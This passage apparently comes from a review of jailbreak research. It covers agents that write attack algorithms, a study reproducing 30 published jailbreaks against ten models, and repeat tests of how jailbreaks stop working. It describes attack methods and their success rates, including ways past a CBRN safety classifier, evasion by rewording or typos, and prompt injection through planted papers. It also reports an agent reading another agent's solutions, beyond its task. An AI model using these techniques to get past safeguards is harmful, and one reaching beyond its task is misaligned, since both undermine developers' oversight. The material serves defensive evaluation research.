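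When an attack failed, the attacker analysed the failure and proposed a revised or different strategy. It wrote eight new attempts per request in the first round and one in each later round. Wang and colleagues also trained it on its successful attacks. After this process, it broke 73% of requests, counting a request as broken if any of eight attempts worked. It also broke 57% on another hardened model it had not trained against.

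At first, about a quarter of successful attacks used fiction and role play, more than any other strategy. After Wang and colleagues trained the target to refuse the successful attacks, that share fell below 5%, and attacks phrased in abstract technical language or as indirect, hypothetical questions became the most common. After more training, the attacker's success rate fell to 7%.

These figures measure the combined effect of the papers and the attacker's later learning, so the papers' contribution can't be isolated. They still show that an attacker that starts with published methods can switch to others when the first ones stop working.

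### Taking the library away

*Claudini* (2026), a study of agents that write attack algorithms, reports the largest effect of published methods. The agents write programs rather than jailbreaks. Each program searches for a short string of text that forces the target to produce a chosen output when added to a prompt. These programs need the target's weights, so the experiments apply to white-box attacks.

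The researchers gave each agent a collection of existing algorithms with their results, and a script that scored any new algorithm under a fixed computing budget. The agent read the earlier results, wrote a new version, ran it on a computing cluster and used the score to plan the next one. Each new version went into the collection, so later attempts could build on it.

The score was a loss, which measures how improbable the target model makes the text that the attacker wants. For an added string $x$ and a wanted text of $T$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$, it is

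$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(t_i\mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Lower is better, and zero would mean that the target always produces the wanted text. This comparison used random sequences of ten tokens as the wanted texts and the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B as the target. Random text is a good test of the algorithm itself because it has no meaning that the algorithm could exploit.

In the full condition, agents received 33 published methods and their scores. In the reduced condition, they received only one, an influential early method called GCG, but had access to the internet. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

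| Agent | Lowest loss with GCG and the internet | Lowest loss with 33 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

For Opus 4.6, the library lowered the loss by 2, which makes the wanted text at least seven times as probable. For GPT-5.5, it lowered the loss by almost 5, which makes the text at least 140 times as probable. The strongest published method had a loss of 3.78 with its default settings, and the best published methods reached losses between 1.4 and 1.7 after automatic tuning. Both agents did better than the tuned methods only when they had the library.

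Internet access did not make up for the missing library. Opus 4.6 found a relevant published method online without being told to search, and downloaded a small extra model to make the method work. It then did much better than the best untuned method but far worse than it did with the library. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the settings of GCG. At one point it noticed another agent running on the same machines, read that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and resumed it from before this happened.

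The experiment is strong evidence that prepared published methods help an agent, but weaker evidence about retrieval. The 33 methods came as working code, adapted to the task, with scores showing which were best. Agents in the reduced condition had neither the ideas nor the code and scores, and they started from a much weaker method. People had already found, extracted, implemented and validated the attacks for the agents with the full library. Agents in the reduced condition had to do all of that themselves, without being told to look for published work. A third condition, in which agents were told to search and given time to build a library, would more closely resemble a generator that retrieves attacks.

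The comparison also uses only one reported run for each agent and condition, and it measures loss on the texts the agents practised on. The gaps are probably too large for ordinary variation to explain, but their exact sizes may not repeat.

The choice of agent mattered almost as much as the library. With all 33 methods, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached a loss of 0.28, close to that of Opus 4.6. GLM 5.1 reached only 1.89, nearly as poor as Opus 4.6's result without the library. Two teams that retrieve the same papers may therefore end up with attacks of very different strength.

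### Whether a lower loss meant better attacks

The researchers also gave agents with the full library a more realistic task: attacking GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if it made the model classify a harmful request as safe. The agents developed their algorithms on one request, and the researchers then tested the algorithms on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

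The best existing method got 19 of these 40 requests (47.5%) past the filter. Claude Opus 4.6 ran the development process twice, and the best algorithms from the two runs got 30 (75%) and 32 (80%) past it. The difference is too large to be explained by the small number of requests, but it may be somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best algorithm from each run by its success on the same 40 requests. They chose the best existing method in the same way, but from fewer candidates.

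The algorithms from the random-text task also worked for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is supposed to treat as data. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model specially trained to resist prompt injection, the best agent-written algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the strongest tuned existing method succeeded on 82%. The agents had never seen this model or task, so they had not simply fitted their algorithms to the original targets.

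### Better methods or more attempts

Wen and colleagues tested JailbreakSkill on much newer models than AutoRedTeamer was tested on, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They began with 16 attacks, which they call skills, drawn from papers, code repositories and web pages. Their main experiments show how useful a varied collection of attacks is and whether an agent can improve on it. All of these experiments include the 16 skills, so none is a direct counterpart to *Claudini*'s reduced condition.

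Each of the 16 skills had one attempt at every request in HarmBench and in AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests. The best single skill for each target and benchmark succeeded on an average of 54.0% of requests, while all 16 together succeeded on 72.6%. On HarmBench, about 11 skills per target succeeded on at least one request where every other skill failed. The best skill overall, which presents a request as an equation to solve in code, never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the AdvBench test.

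With ten attempts per request, the library succeeded on 72.0% of AdvBench requests and 68.1% of HarmBench requests, averaged over eight models. TAP, which writes and refines its own prompts, reached 70.9% and 54.6%. Against GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, TAP did better on AdvBench, by almost 25 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the library did better on HarmBench. When Wen and colleagues picked skills in random order, the library fell to 63.9% on AdvBench, below TAP, so some of its benefit came from choosing skills well, as with AutoRedTeamer.

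In the second stage, the agent studied its failures and used them to write new skills. It kept any new skill that broke at least one request the earlier skills had not. Wen and colleagues report large gains from this stage, but it also gave each unbroken request up to 20 more attempts. Their results for the other methods show what extra attempts can do without any new skills. The table gives averages over the five models that they tested with both budgets:

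| Method | AdvBench, 10 attempts | AdvBench, 30 attempts | HarmBench, 10 attempts | HarmBench, 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakSkill | 56.7% | 74.2% | 54.5% | 67.9% |
| TAP | 62.8% | 75.1% | 39.8% | 51.1% |
| ReNeLLM | 41.1% | 57.5% | 45.7% | 63.5% |
| PAIR | 33.2% | 46.5% | 33.2% | 43.5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.5% | 52.5% | 17.9% | 39.7% |

JailbreakSkill gained 17.5 points on AdvBench and 13.4 on HarmBench. The other methods gained 12 to 26 points on AdvBench and 10 to 22 on HarmBench. They include ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and nests them in scenarios. So on average, the benefit of writing new skills is hard to distinguish from the benefit of making more attempts.

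GPT-5.4 is an exception. On AdvBench, JailbreakSkill's success rate against it rose 48.6 points, from 13.9% to 62.5%, while no other method gained more than about 16 points. Extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain that. On HarmBench, JailbreakSkill gained only 14.2 points against GPT-5.4, about the same as ReNeLLM.

A transfer test gives better evidence that some of the new skills were real improvements. Wen and colleagues tried seven of them, unchanged, once on each of 55 requests from a third benchmark. The skills succeeded 29.1% of the time on average against the models for which the agent had developed them. One skill developed on GPT-5.4 succeeded on 49.1% of the requests against that model, and on 70.9% against each of two models not used in its development. Other skills barely worked on one of those two models, GLM 5.2. So the agent produced some broadly useful attacks and others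 whose success depended heavily on the target model.

### Recombination and invention

An agent can beat every method in its library without having a new idea. *Claudini* traced how each successful algorithm developed and found that most progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. In one of the two runs against OpenAI's filter, the best algorithm was a hybrid of two published attacks. The best algorithm from the other run added a search technique to a third published attack.

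According to their record of the random-text task, the best algorithm began as a merger of two earlier versions, both built from published parts. The agent then tried 46 variants that differed only in their settings, and the best of these reached the loss of 0.12. Automatic tuning of the published methods had done much worse, so the combination mattered as well as the settings.

The researchers found a few new ideas, mainly ways for an algorithm to escape when it stops making progress. On the random-text task, the versions built around these ideas reached losses of 0.37 and 0.90, worse than the recombined method. Against OpenAI's filter, the algorithm that reached 80% included such a mechanism, but the run without it reached 75%, a difference of two requests. The agent usefully brought the mechanism into attack research but did not invent it. It was already a standard technique in another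 field, and the paper cites a 2003 handbook chapter on it.

The evidence from jailbreaks in ordinary language is less detailed but supports the same conclusion. One strategy that Wen and colleagues describe as novel is a skill that presents a request as an unfinished document to complete. Their starting library already contained attacks that ask the target to complete code or fill in a table. The new skill may work much better, but the idea looks like an extension of a known family.

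Wang and colleagues' attacker arrived at a strategy very similar to published attacks that spread a request over several turns of conversation, although none of its ten source papers covered this strategy. The attacker may have derived it from its failed attempts, or the underlying model may have learned it in training.

Agents may still be able to invent attacks. *Claudini* suggests that its set-up may have held the agents back, because an agent had to run a complete attack before learning anything from an idea. A human researcher would test parts of the idea first and look at how they failed. The paper therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. It also reports that its two best agents, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, independently settled on the same algorithmic idea, and suggests that this idea may be a local optimum, meaning a solution that small changes cannot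 improve. If so, running more agents on the same library may produce several versions of one attack instead of a wider range.

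## A reproduction study: thirty published attacks against ten models

Success rates from different jailbreak papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own requests, target and judge. Fang and colleagues built Jailbreak Foundry to remove those differences. It rebuilds attacks from their published descriptions and runs them all in the same test. The study covers 30 attacks from 26 papers, four of which describe two variants each. The papers date from October 2023 to December 2025, so the results also show how attacks of different ages perform against the same model.

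### From a paper to a working attack

Three language model agents build each attack. The planner, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the whole paper, including the appendices, where researchers often put their exact prompts. It writes a specification that lists the attack's steps, prompt templates, settings and stopping rules. If the paper links to official code, the planner downloads it and uses it to settle details the text leaves unclear.

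The coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes a program from the specification and tests it until it runs without errors. The auditor, GPT-5.1 Codex, then compares the code with the specification line by line, without running it. If a step is missing or different, the auditor sends the code back with a list of corrections. No attack went through more than five rounds. A shared library handles routine work such as sending requests and logging replies, so the coder only has to write the attack itself.

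Building an attack took 28 minutes on average, not including the full test that follows, and ranged from 3 to 96 minutes. In a sample of 12 attacks, it used about 3.9 million tokens per attack, most of them cached text that the models had already processed.

The auditor is instructed to check the code against the specification and not to read the paper. If the planner misunderstands the paper, the coder will build the wrong attack and the auditor will approve it, unless official code reveals the mistake. Fang and colleagues tried replacing or removing agents on three attacks: GTA, which places the request in a game-theory scenario over several turns; ReNeLLM; and PUZZLED, which hides words in puzzles.

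| Agents used | GTA | ReNeLLM | PUZZLED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 100% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 as planner | 46% | 54% | 82% |
| No planner | 94% | 58% | 72% |
| No auditor | 98% | 56% | 74% |

For GTA, a bad specification did far more harm than no specification. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be chance, but a 54-point drop is too large to be chance. The target in the GTA runs was GPT-4o, whose measured robustness to the attack rose from zero to 54% only because a different model had read the paper.

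### Checking the copies against the papers

The system next runs each copy under the conditions of the original paper, with the same target, requests and settings, and the same judge where possible. The deviation is

$$\Delta = \text{ASR}_{\text{copy}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{paper}}$$

Over the 30 attacks, the mean deviation is +0.26 points. That looks nearly perfect, but it is so small partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. Individual deviations run from −16 to +20 points, with 14 copies above the published rate, 14 below and two equal to it. Ignoring the direction, the average gap is 5.9 points, and 18 of the 30 copies are within five points of the paper. (The 5.9 comes from the success rates in the study's main table. Three of the differences printed beside them do not match those rates, and using the printed differences would give 5.7.)

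Some of this is probably sampling noise. More than half of the copies' success rates are even whole percentages, which suggests that many of the tests used about 50 requests. If an attack's true success rate is 80%, the standard error with 50 requests is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{50}}\approx 5.7\text{ points}$$

So a typical gap of about six points does not show that the copies are wrong, but the check would also often miss a copy that is five points weaker than the original.

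Another problem with the mean deviation is that the system repairs copies that fall well short of the paper's result but not those that far exceed it. When a copy falls more than ten points short, another agent, Claude Code, looks for the cause and makes one attempt to fix it. Six attacks went through this step and five improved, which reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. By these figures, the repairs raised the mean deviation of all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points. Without them it would have been around −1.5, which is still close to zero but less striking than +0.26.

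The copy of SATA-MLM exceeded its published rate by the most, reaching 88% compared with 68%. The attack masks a harmful word and gives the target a side task that leads it to fill in the gap. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to stronger retries and a more consistent choice of which word to mask. If so, the copy is a somewhat better attack than the original, and its results on other models may overstate how well the original would do.

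ISA, which rewords a request to change its apparent intent, had the largest shortfall. The copy reached 56% against a published 72%, and the repair attempt did not help. The agent concluded that the core logic matched the official code and that the gap probably came from details such as message formatting and limits on reply length. Settings that few people would think to report can apparently weaken an attack considerably.

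The team also compared four copies with the official code by hand, scoring each on eight criteria. All four passed, with scores of 12 to 16 out of 16. One of them, ReNeLLM, still had a success rate 13.5 percentage points above the paper's, so closely matching the official code does not guarantee a similar success rate.

### What the official code adds

Official code was available for 22 of the 30 attacks. To measure how much the code helped, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five of these attacks from their papers alone. In the other condition, the agents read the official code but did not run it. All five attacks targeted GPT-4o.

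| Attack | Published rate | Copy from the paper alone | Copy with official code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 100% | 51.4% | 100% |
| SATA-MLM | 68% | 53.2% | 88% |
| SATA-ELP | 48% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87% |
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96% |

The reported average success rates are 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, and averages recalculated from the individual rates are within a percentage point of these. Simple attacks worked almost as well without the code. EquaCode, for example, is mostly a template that presents the request as an equation inside a program, and a paper can print a template in full. GTA needs much more supporting code around its prompts, and its success rate fell by almost half without it. The code rarely contained a new idea and mainly supplied default settings, formatting and retry rules.

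A tester who had only the GTA paper would have measured GPT-4o's robustness at about 49% against an attack that, when built correctly, succeeded on every request. Nothing in the output would have looked wrong, because the weak copy ran and succeeded about half the time.

Official code probably adds less than 20 points for a typical attack. The team chose the five partly because the copies made with code had beaten the published rates by so much, which favours attacks where code helped. Across all 30 attacks, the 22 copies made with official code averaged 2 points above their papers, while the eight made without it averaged about 4.5 points below. The difference of six or seven points is only a rough estimate of the code's effect, because the two groups contain different attacks and three of the eight papers without code used human judges, while the reproduction used GPT-4o.

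### Ten models in one test

In the common test, every attack used requests from AdvBench, and GPT-4o judged every response. The ten targets ranged from Llama 2 7B Chat, released in 2023, to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Each attack kept the settings from its own paper, including the number of tries. GTA and PAIR used far more tokens per request than EquaCode did, so the results do not compare the attacks at equal token use.

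Twenty of the 30 attacks still succeeded at least half the time on six or more of the ten models, and the strongest exceeded 90% on eight. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest mean success rate reported, at 78.8%, and every attack succeeded at least half the time against it. GPT-4o followed at 74.5% and the open model Qwen3 14B at 71.4%.

Two newer OpenAI models did much better on average:

| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
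|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 29.5% | 9.13% |
| Attacks that never succeeded | 6 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Most successful attack | JAIL-CON-CIT, 94% | Mousetrap, 82% |

GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download, appears to be the more robust of the two by a wide margin. But Mousetrap, which makes the target decode a disguised request step by step, succeeded on 82% of requests, and RTS, which embeds the request in a crime report, succeeded on 51.1%. These two attacks account for almost half of the mean attack success rate against the model. The other 28 average only 5%, so a tester without those two would have reported a robustness of 95%.

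The mean also changes little when an attack exposes a serious weakness. JAIL-CON mixes a harmful task with a harmless one, and its two variants succeeded against GPT-5.1 94% and 90% of the time. Without them, the mean for GPT-5.1 would be 25.0% instead of 29.5%.

Averages over types of attack can mislead in the same way. On GPT-5.1, attacks that try many independent variants of a prompt had a mean success rate of 50.9%, compared with 26.8% for attacks that adapt to the target's replies. On GPT-4, the adaptive attacks did better, at 71.5% compared with 45.0%. Fang and colleagues conclude that the best search strategy depends on the target. But the first group contains only five attacks, and two of them are the JAIL-CON variants, which come from the same paper. Without those two, the group's mean on GPT-5.1 falls to 23.5%, slightly below that of the adaptive attacks.

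The evidence on format is somewhat better, though it also rests on few attacks. Three attacks from three different papers write the request as code, a database query or another structured document. Their success rates averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, although OpenAI released the two models within a few months of each other. Fang and colleagues suggest that developers train commercial assistants to handle structured requests reliably and that attackers can exploit this, but they did not test the explanation.

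### Whether older attacks fail more often

If developers patch attacks as they learn of them, older attacks should fail more often. The paper highlights several results that bear on this. The last column of the table gives each reproduced attack's success rate on the model from its original paper, as a positive control.

| Target | Attack | Published | Success rate on this target | Copy on the original target |
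|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | DeepInception | November 2023 | 0% | 42% |
| GPT-5.1 | TAP | December 2023 | 0% | 86% |
| GPT-5.1 | AIR | October 2024 | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | AIM | June 2025 | 0% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 | JAIL-CON-CIT | October 2025 | 94% | 90.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Mousetrap | February 2025 | 82% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | JAIL-CON-CIT | October 2025 | 0% | 90.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | RTS | October 2025 | 51.1% | 92% |
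| GPT-OSS-120B | EquaCode | December 2025 | 2% | 96% |

An attack's age did not consistently predict whether it worked on GPT-5.1. The two attacks from 2023 never worked and one from October 2025 nearly always did, but the two published in between broke this pattern. AIM, which encodes the words of the request, failed completely even though it had been public for only five months when OpenAI released the model. The older of the two, AIR, refers to the harmful content only indirectly, and it succeeded 78% of the time after 13 months in public.

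GPT-OSS-120B provides a cleaner test because its weights have not changed since OpenAI released them in August 2025. JAIL-CON and EquaCode appeared after that date, so OpenAI could not have used either paper to train the model, yet they succeeded only 0% and 2% of the time, respectively. Mousetrap was the most successful attack on this model, even though it had been public for six months before the release and OpenAI had time to patch it.

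These failures must have some other cause, such as training against similar techniques, general safety training or the model's inability to do the unusual tasks these attacks require. The results don't show which explanation is right, but they show that a low success rate is poor evidence of a patch, even for an attack that works well on other models.

An attack's age is also a poor guide to whether it will work unless the target model is known. Every attack in the study, including those from 2023, broke GPT-3.5 Turbo at least half the time. An attack becomes outdated only for models whose developers have had the chance and reason to defend against it, so a library of old jailbreaks remains dangerous to anyone still running an old model.

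The publication date of an adaptive attack can also be misleading. TAP's strength, for example, depends on the language model that writes its prompts. TAP scored 0% on GPT-5.1 here, but in Wen and colleagues' JailbreakSkill experiments it succeeded on more than 13.9% of AdvBench requests against the newer GPT-5.4. The two studies also used different judges and settings, so the reason for the gap is uncertain, but a single 0% result is not enough to conclude that TAP has been patched.

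These results contradict the simple rule that old attacks fail and new ones work. They don't show how much age matters on average, because the results in the table are mostly extreme and Fang and colleagues do not report a correlation between publication date and success. The attacks from 2023 and 2025 also differ in technique, so a comparison at one time can't isolate the effect of age. That would require testing the same attacks repeatedly over months.

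### What the study leaves out

The 30 attacks are a small and selective sample. Fang and colleagues included only papers that report results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, another public set of harmful requests. They also excluded attacks that use images or need the target's weights. Their slides cite a dataset of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024, and the study includes ten papers from those years. They describe all 30 copies as high-fidelity but don't say how many papers the system tried and failed to reproduce. If there were many, the success of these 30 is weaker evidence of what a retrieving generator would achieve with an arbitrary paper.

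The AdvBench requests are old too. They have been public since 2023, and developers may have trained their newer models to refuse them or similar requests. A low success rate on AdvBench could therefore reflect familiarity with the request as well as resistance to the attack. Testing old attacks with new requests would help to tell the two apart.

Almost all of the evidence that the copies are faithful comes from older models, with GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the target in 28 of the 30 comparisons with published results. Those comparisons make it unlikely that a zero on GPT-5.1 is due to code that does not work at all. They are weaker evidence against subtler faults, because a copy with a missing retry or a slightly wrong format might still break GPT-4o most of the time and fail on a model that is harder to break.

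Using one automated judge makes the results consistent, but any error in its judgment can affect every comparison. The many zeros suggest that GPT-4o rarely mistakes a refusal for a success, but they don't show how well it judges garbled or partial answers. Attacks that scramble a request are especially likely to produce such answers.

How the system handles failed calls could add a smaller error. When a call to a language model keeps failing, the system excludes that attempt from the success rate so that technical faults don't count as robustness. But if a provider's filter blocks a request by returning an error, the system may exclude that attempt too, and the results will then understate how well the product, with its filter, resists attacks.

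The study also includes no attacks that were private at the time of the test. It can show that some published attacks still work on models released a year later, but not how they compare with unpublished attacks.

### Hostile text in papers and repositories

In the experiments, the researchers selected the papers that Jailbreak Foundry started from. The software that Fang and colleagues distribute now includes a search step. By default, it searches the preprint server arXiv for jailbreak papers from the last 14 days, keeps practical text-only attacks that do not need the target's weights, and then builds and tests them. The search step makes the software a full retrieving generator, and its agents may read a paper before any person has.

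Anyone can post a paper or repository, and either could contain instructions aimed at the agents, which is a form of prompt injection. Such instructions are unusually hard to filter out of jailbreak papers, which legitimately contain text written to make language models disobey. The planner has to copy that text exactly, so a filter that removed everything suspicious would also remove the attack. Fang and colleagues list stronger safeguards for untrusted papers and repositories among their future work.

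Dividing the work between agents adds to the risk. If the planner followed a hostile instruction and wrote it into the specification, the coder would treat it as part of the attack, and the coder can run commands on the tester's computer. The auditor would be unlikely to catch the instruction, because it assumes the specification is correct. Official code might expose the discrepancy, unless whoever planted the instruction also wrote that code.

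Hostile text could also corrupt the measurement without harming the computer. For example, a passage could cause the planner to leave out an important step. The attack would run and pass its audit but fail against the target, making the target seem robust. Comparing the copy's success rate with the one reported in the paper would usually catch this, unless the paper were a fake that reported a similarly low rate.

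## Repeat tests over time: how published jailbreaks stop working

A repeat test runs the same attacks on successive versions of a model. The thirty-attack study compared old and new attacks at one time, so it could not separate the effect of an attack's age from that of its technique. A repeat test keeps the technique fixed and can show when an attack stopped working. The earliest such studies date from 2023 and 2024. Developers have long since replaced the models tested, but these studies include checks that the newer tests lack.

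### Community prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They sorted similar prompts into families, took 55 prompts from the 11 largest, and combined these with questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They ran the combined prompts on three date-stamped versions of GPT-3.5. They also tested 129 prompts from smaller families.

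| GPT-3.5 version (2023) | Plain question | Large families, mean | Large families, best prompt | Small families, mean | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Almost nothing changed between March and June. On the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts from large families succeeded less than 10% of the time.

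All three versions of GPT-3.5 answered about 41% of the plain questions, so OpenAI had not made the model stricter about the questions themselves. The rate is high because many questions were mild. The March version answered 80% of the plain questions asking for financial advice but under 1% of those about fraud. By November, the model was only a quarter as likely to answer a question put inside a well-known jailbreak as one asked directly.

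Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 equals, inside the prompts that had stopped working. The November version refused those too. Since the questions were harmless, the model or a filter in front of it must have been reacting to the text around them. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

There is another possible reading. A jailbreak wrapper often tells the model to abandon its rules, and a model with better judgement might refuse the whole message for that reason. Rewording helps to decide between the two explanations, because a defence that responds to meaning should still work when the meaning stays the same. Shen and colleagues reworded the prompts from the large families in several ways and ran them on the November version again:

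| Change to the prompt | Mean success rate | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| Rewording by a language model, first instruction | 37.6% | 68.7% |
| Rewording by a language model, second instruction | 35.9% | 71.4% |
| Typos in 1% of words | 26.9% | 51.7% |
| Typos in 5% of words | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| Typos in 10% of words | 27.9% | 85.7% |

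Typos in one word in twenty nearly quadrupled the mean success rate. Translation and rewording had similar effects without typos, so the increase doesn't seem to come just from typos weakening a model's safety training in some general way. The defence seems to have depended heavily on wording, and the original test mostly measured whether it detected a known text.

Rewording revived the jailbreaks less than these figures suggest. Even the highest mean, 38.8%, is slightly below the 41.6% for plain questions, so the average reworded prompt no longer did much worse than a plain question but still offered no advantage, although the best prompts did become useful again. It usually took seven to ten rewordings to find one that beat the original's success rate, or up to about three for the best prompts, so some of the increase may also come from selecting versions that scored well by chance.

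Three of the 129 prompts from small families still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November without any rewording. Two came from Discord and one from FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website. These three prompts barely affect the mean success rate for small families, which is 16.2%. A safeguard built from popular jailbreaks could easily miss obscure ones, which would make them especially useful to a generator that retrieves published jailbreaks.

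### Fresh prompts on the same three versions

In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) tested the same three versions of GPT-3.5 with 390 of the same forbidden questions. Takemoto put each question into 24 of the hand-written prompts that Shen and colleagues had collected, and counted the question as broken if any of the 24 worked. The share of questions broken fell from 77.2% for the March version to 66.1% for the June version and 51.3% for the November version.

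A second attack generated new prompts. A program had the target reword each question in milder terms and then tried the result, repeating this up to 25 times per question. This attack succeeded on more than 80% of questions in every version.

Shen and colleagues found a much steeper drop in jailbreak success after the November update than Takemoto, who found a moderate decline. This is partly because Shen and colleagues averaged over prompts, while Takemoto needed only one success in 24 tries, so a few prompts that still worked could keep the rate high. But the November version also answered 34.4% of the questions when Takemoto asked them plainly up to 25 times, so the hand-written prompts added only about 17 percentage points.

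Only the trends in these two studies are comparable. Shen and colleagues found a higher success rate for single plain questions than Takemoto found for 25 tries, which suggests that Takemoto's judge was stricter. Their results for June also differ, since the any-attack rate had already dropped by 11 points but the mean had hardly changed.

Results for fresh prompts were steady, but Takemoto published the method after OpenAI had released all three versions, so OpenAI could not have trained any of them against it. The experiment shows that an update that stopped many known texts did not stop newly written ones, but it cannot show how well a published method works once developers have read about it.

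The other limit is that rewording a question in milder terms can change it into a less harmful one. Huang and colleagues later found that several methods that reword or repeatedly revise requests did much worse under their judge than in the original papers, because the target had answered a different request. The rate of over 80% may be too high for the same reason. This problem would probably affect all three versions similarly, so it casts less doubt on the finding that the rate did not fall.

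### Fortnightly tests and a change of version

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated their tests every two weeks in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, later published as JailbreakRadar. They tested "GPT-3.5" and "GPT-4", names that OpenAI can point to a different version at any time, using attacks that need only the target's replies.

On 16 February 2024, OpenAI moved the name GPT-3.5 from the model's June 2023 version to its January 2024 version. Every method except PAIR then became less successful. Hand-written community prompts and most attacks based on encoding or translation largely stopped working. TAP remained fairly stable, as did GPTFuzz, a program that mutates known jailbreaks. On GPT-4, Chu and colleagues saw only small declines, for one community prompt and a simple encoding.

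GPT-4's results were steadier because the name "GPT-4" referred to the same June 2023 version throughout, which makes it a useful control. The attacks aged by the same number of weeks in both tests, but most of the change came when OpenAI switched versions. GPT-4's steadier results therefore don't show that its defences were better or worse than those of GPT-3.5.

The switch also shows that a test's date can be misleading. According to Shen and colleagues, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 already blocked most popular jailbreaks. But a tester who called the model by its general name in January 2024 would still have reached the June version, on which those jailbreaks worked. The result would describe defences from seven months earlier, so a repeat test needs to record the exact model version.

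Small fluctuations continued after the February switch. Chu and colleagues suspect further unannounced updates, but random variation between responses could also be the cause. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) generated ten responses to each prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five the judge's scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. A tester who takes one response per prompt can easily mistake such variation for an update.

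### Newer models and the problem of ability

In the JailMeter study, published in July 2026, Huang and colleagues ran 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models, using 60 harmful questions. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, and the trend was clearest within a single model family. With 60 questions, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the overall trend is more reliable than any difference between two consecutive releases.

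Huang and colleagues caution that a small model may look safer than a larger one without having better defences. Many jailbreaks give the target a complicated task, such as decoding a message or assembling a request from several parts. A small model may fail at this task and produce something irrelevant, which the judge correctly counts as a failed attack. A larger model can complete the task and then give the harmful answer. A new small model therefore makes a poor comparison with an old large one.

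Testers can check for this by extending the experiment with the sum. They put a harmless request in the same disguise:

- If the model answers correctly, it can follow the attack, and its refusal of the harmful version probably depends on the content.
- If it refuses, it is probably reacting to the disguise.
- If its answer is garbled, it may simply be unable to follow the attack.

Chu and colleagues' results on three successive small Llama models, all now outdated, suggest that a falling average can hide a lot of variation between attacks. AIM is a popular community prompt, and LAA starts from a hand-written template and searches for extra text that makes it work.

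| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| AIM | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Translation into Zulu | 8% | 14% | 21% |
| PAIR | 48% | 46% | 41% |
| TAP | 44% | 47% | 43% |
| LAA | 88% | 88% | 55% |
| Mean over all attacks | 36% | 29% | 26% |

AIM completely stopped working, even though the models answered plain questions more often than before. The two methods that write new prompts, PAIR and TAP, hardly changed. Translation into Zulu became more effective, probably because the newer models understood Zulu better. A tester could have reported the ten-point fall in the mean as a general gain in safety.

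### Three recent Anthropic models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three much newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with requests covering 7,826 harmful aims. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response as harmful.

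The static attacks were six published ways of disguising a request, including encoding it, splitting it up and using role play. TAP and PAP write new text for each request. TAP revises its prompts in response to the target's replies, while PAP makes one attempt using a persuasion strategy. Both methods have been public since about the start of 2024.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
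| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP and PAP combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The static disguises almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Published techniques could still work when reworded. In tests by Wu and colleagues, freshly written versions of 30 published attacks succeeded 11.4% of the time on Opus 4.8. That is far higher than the static disguises' 0.17%, but the comparison is only a rough indication of what new wording adds because the requests and judges were different.

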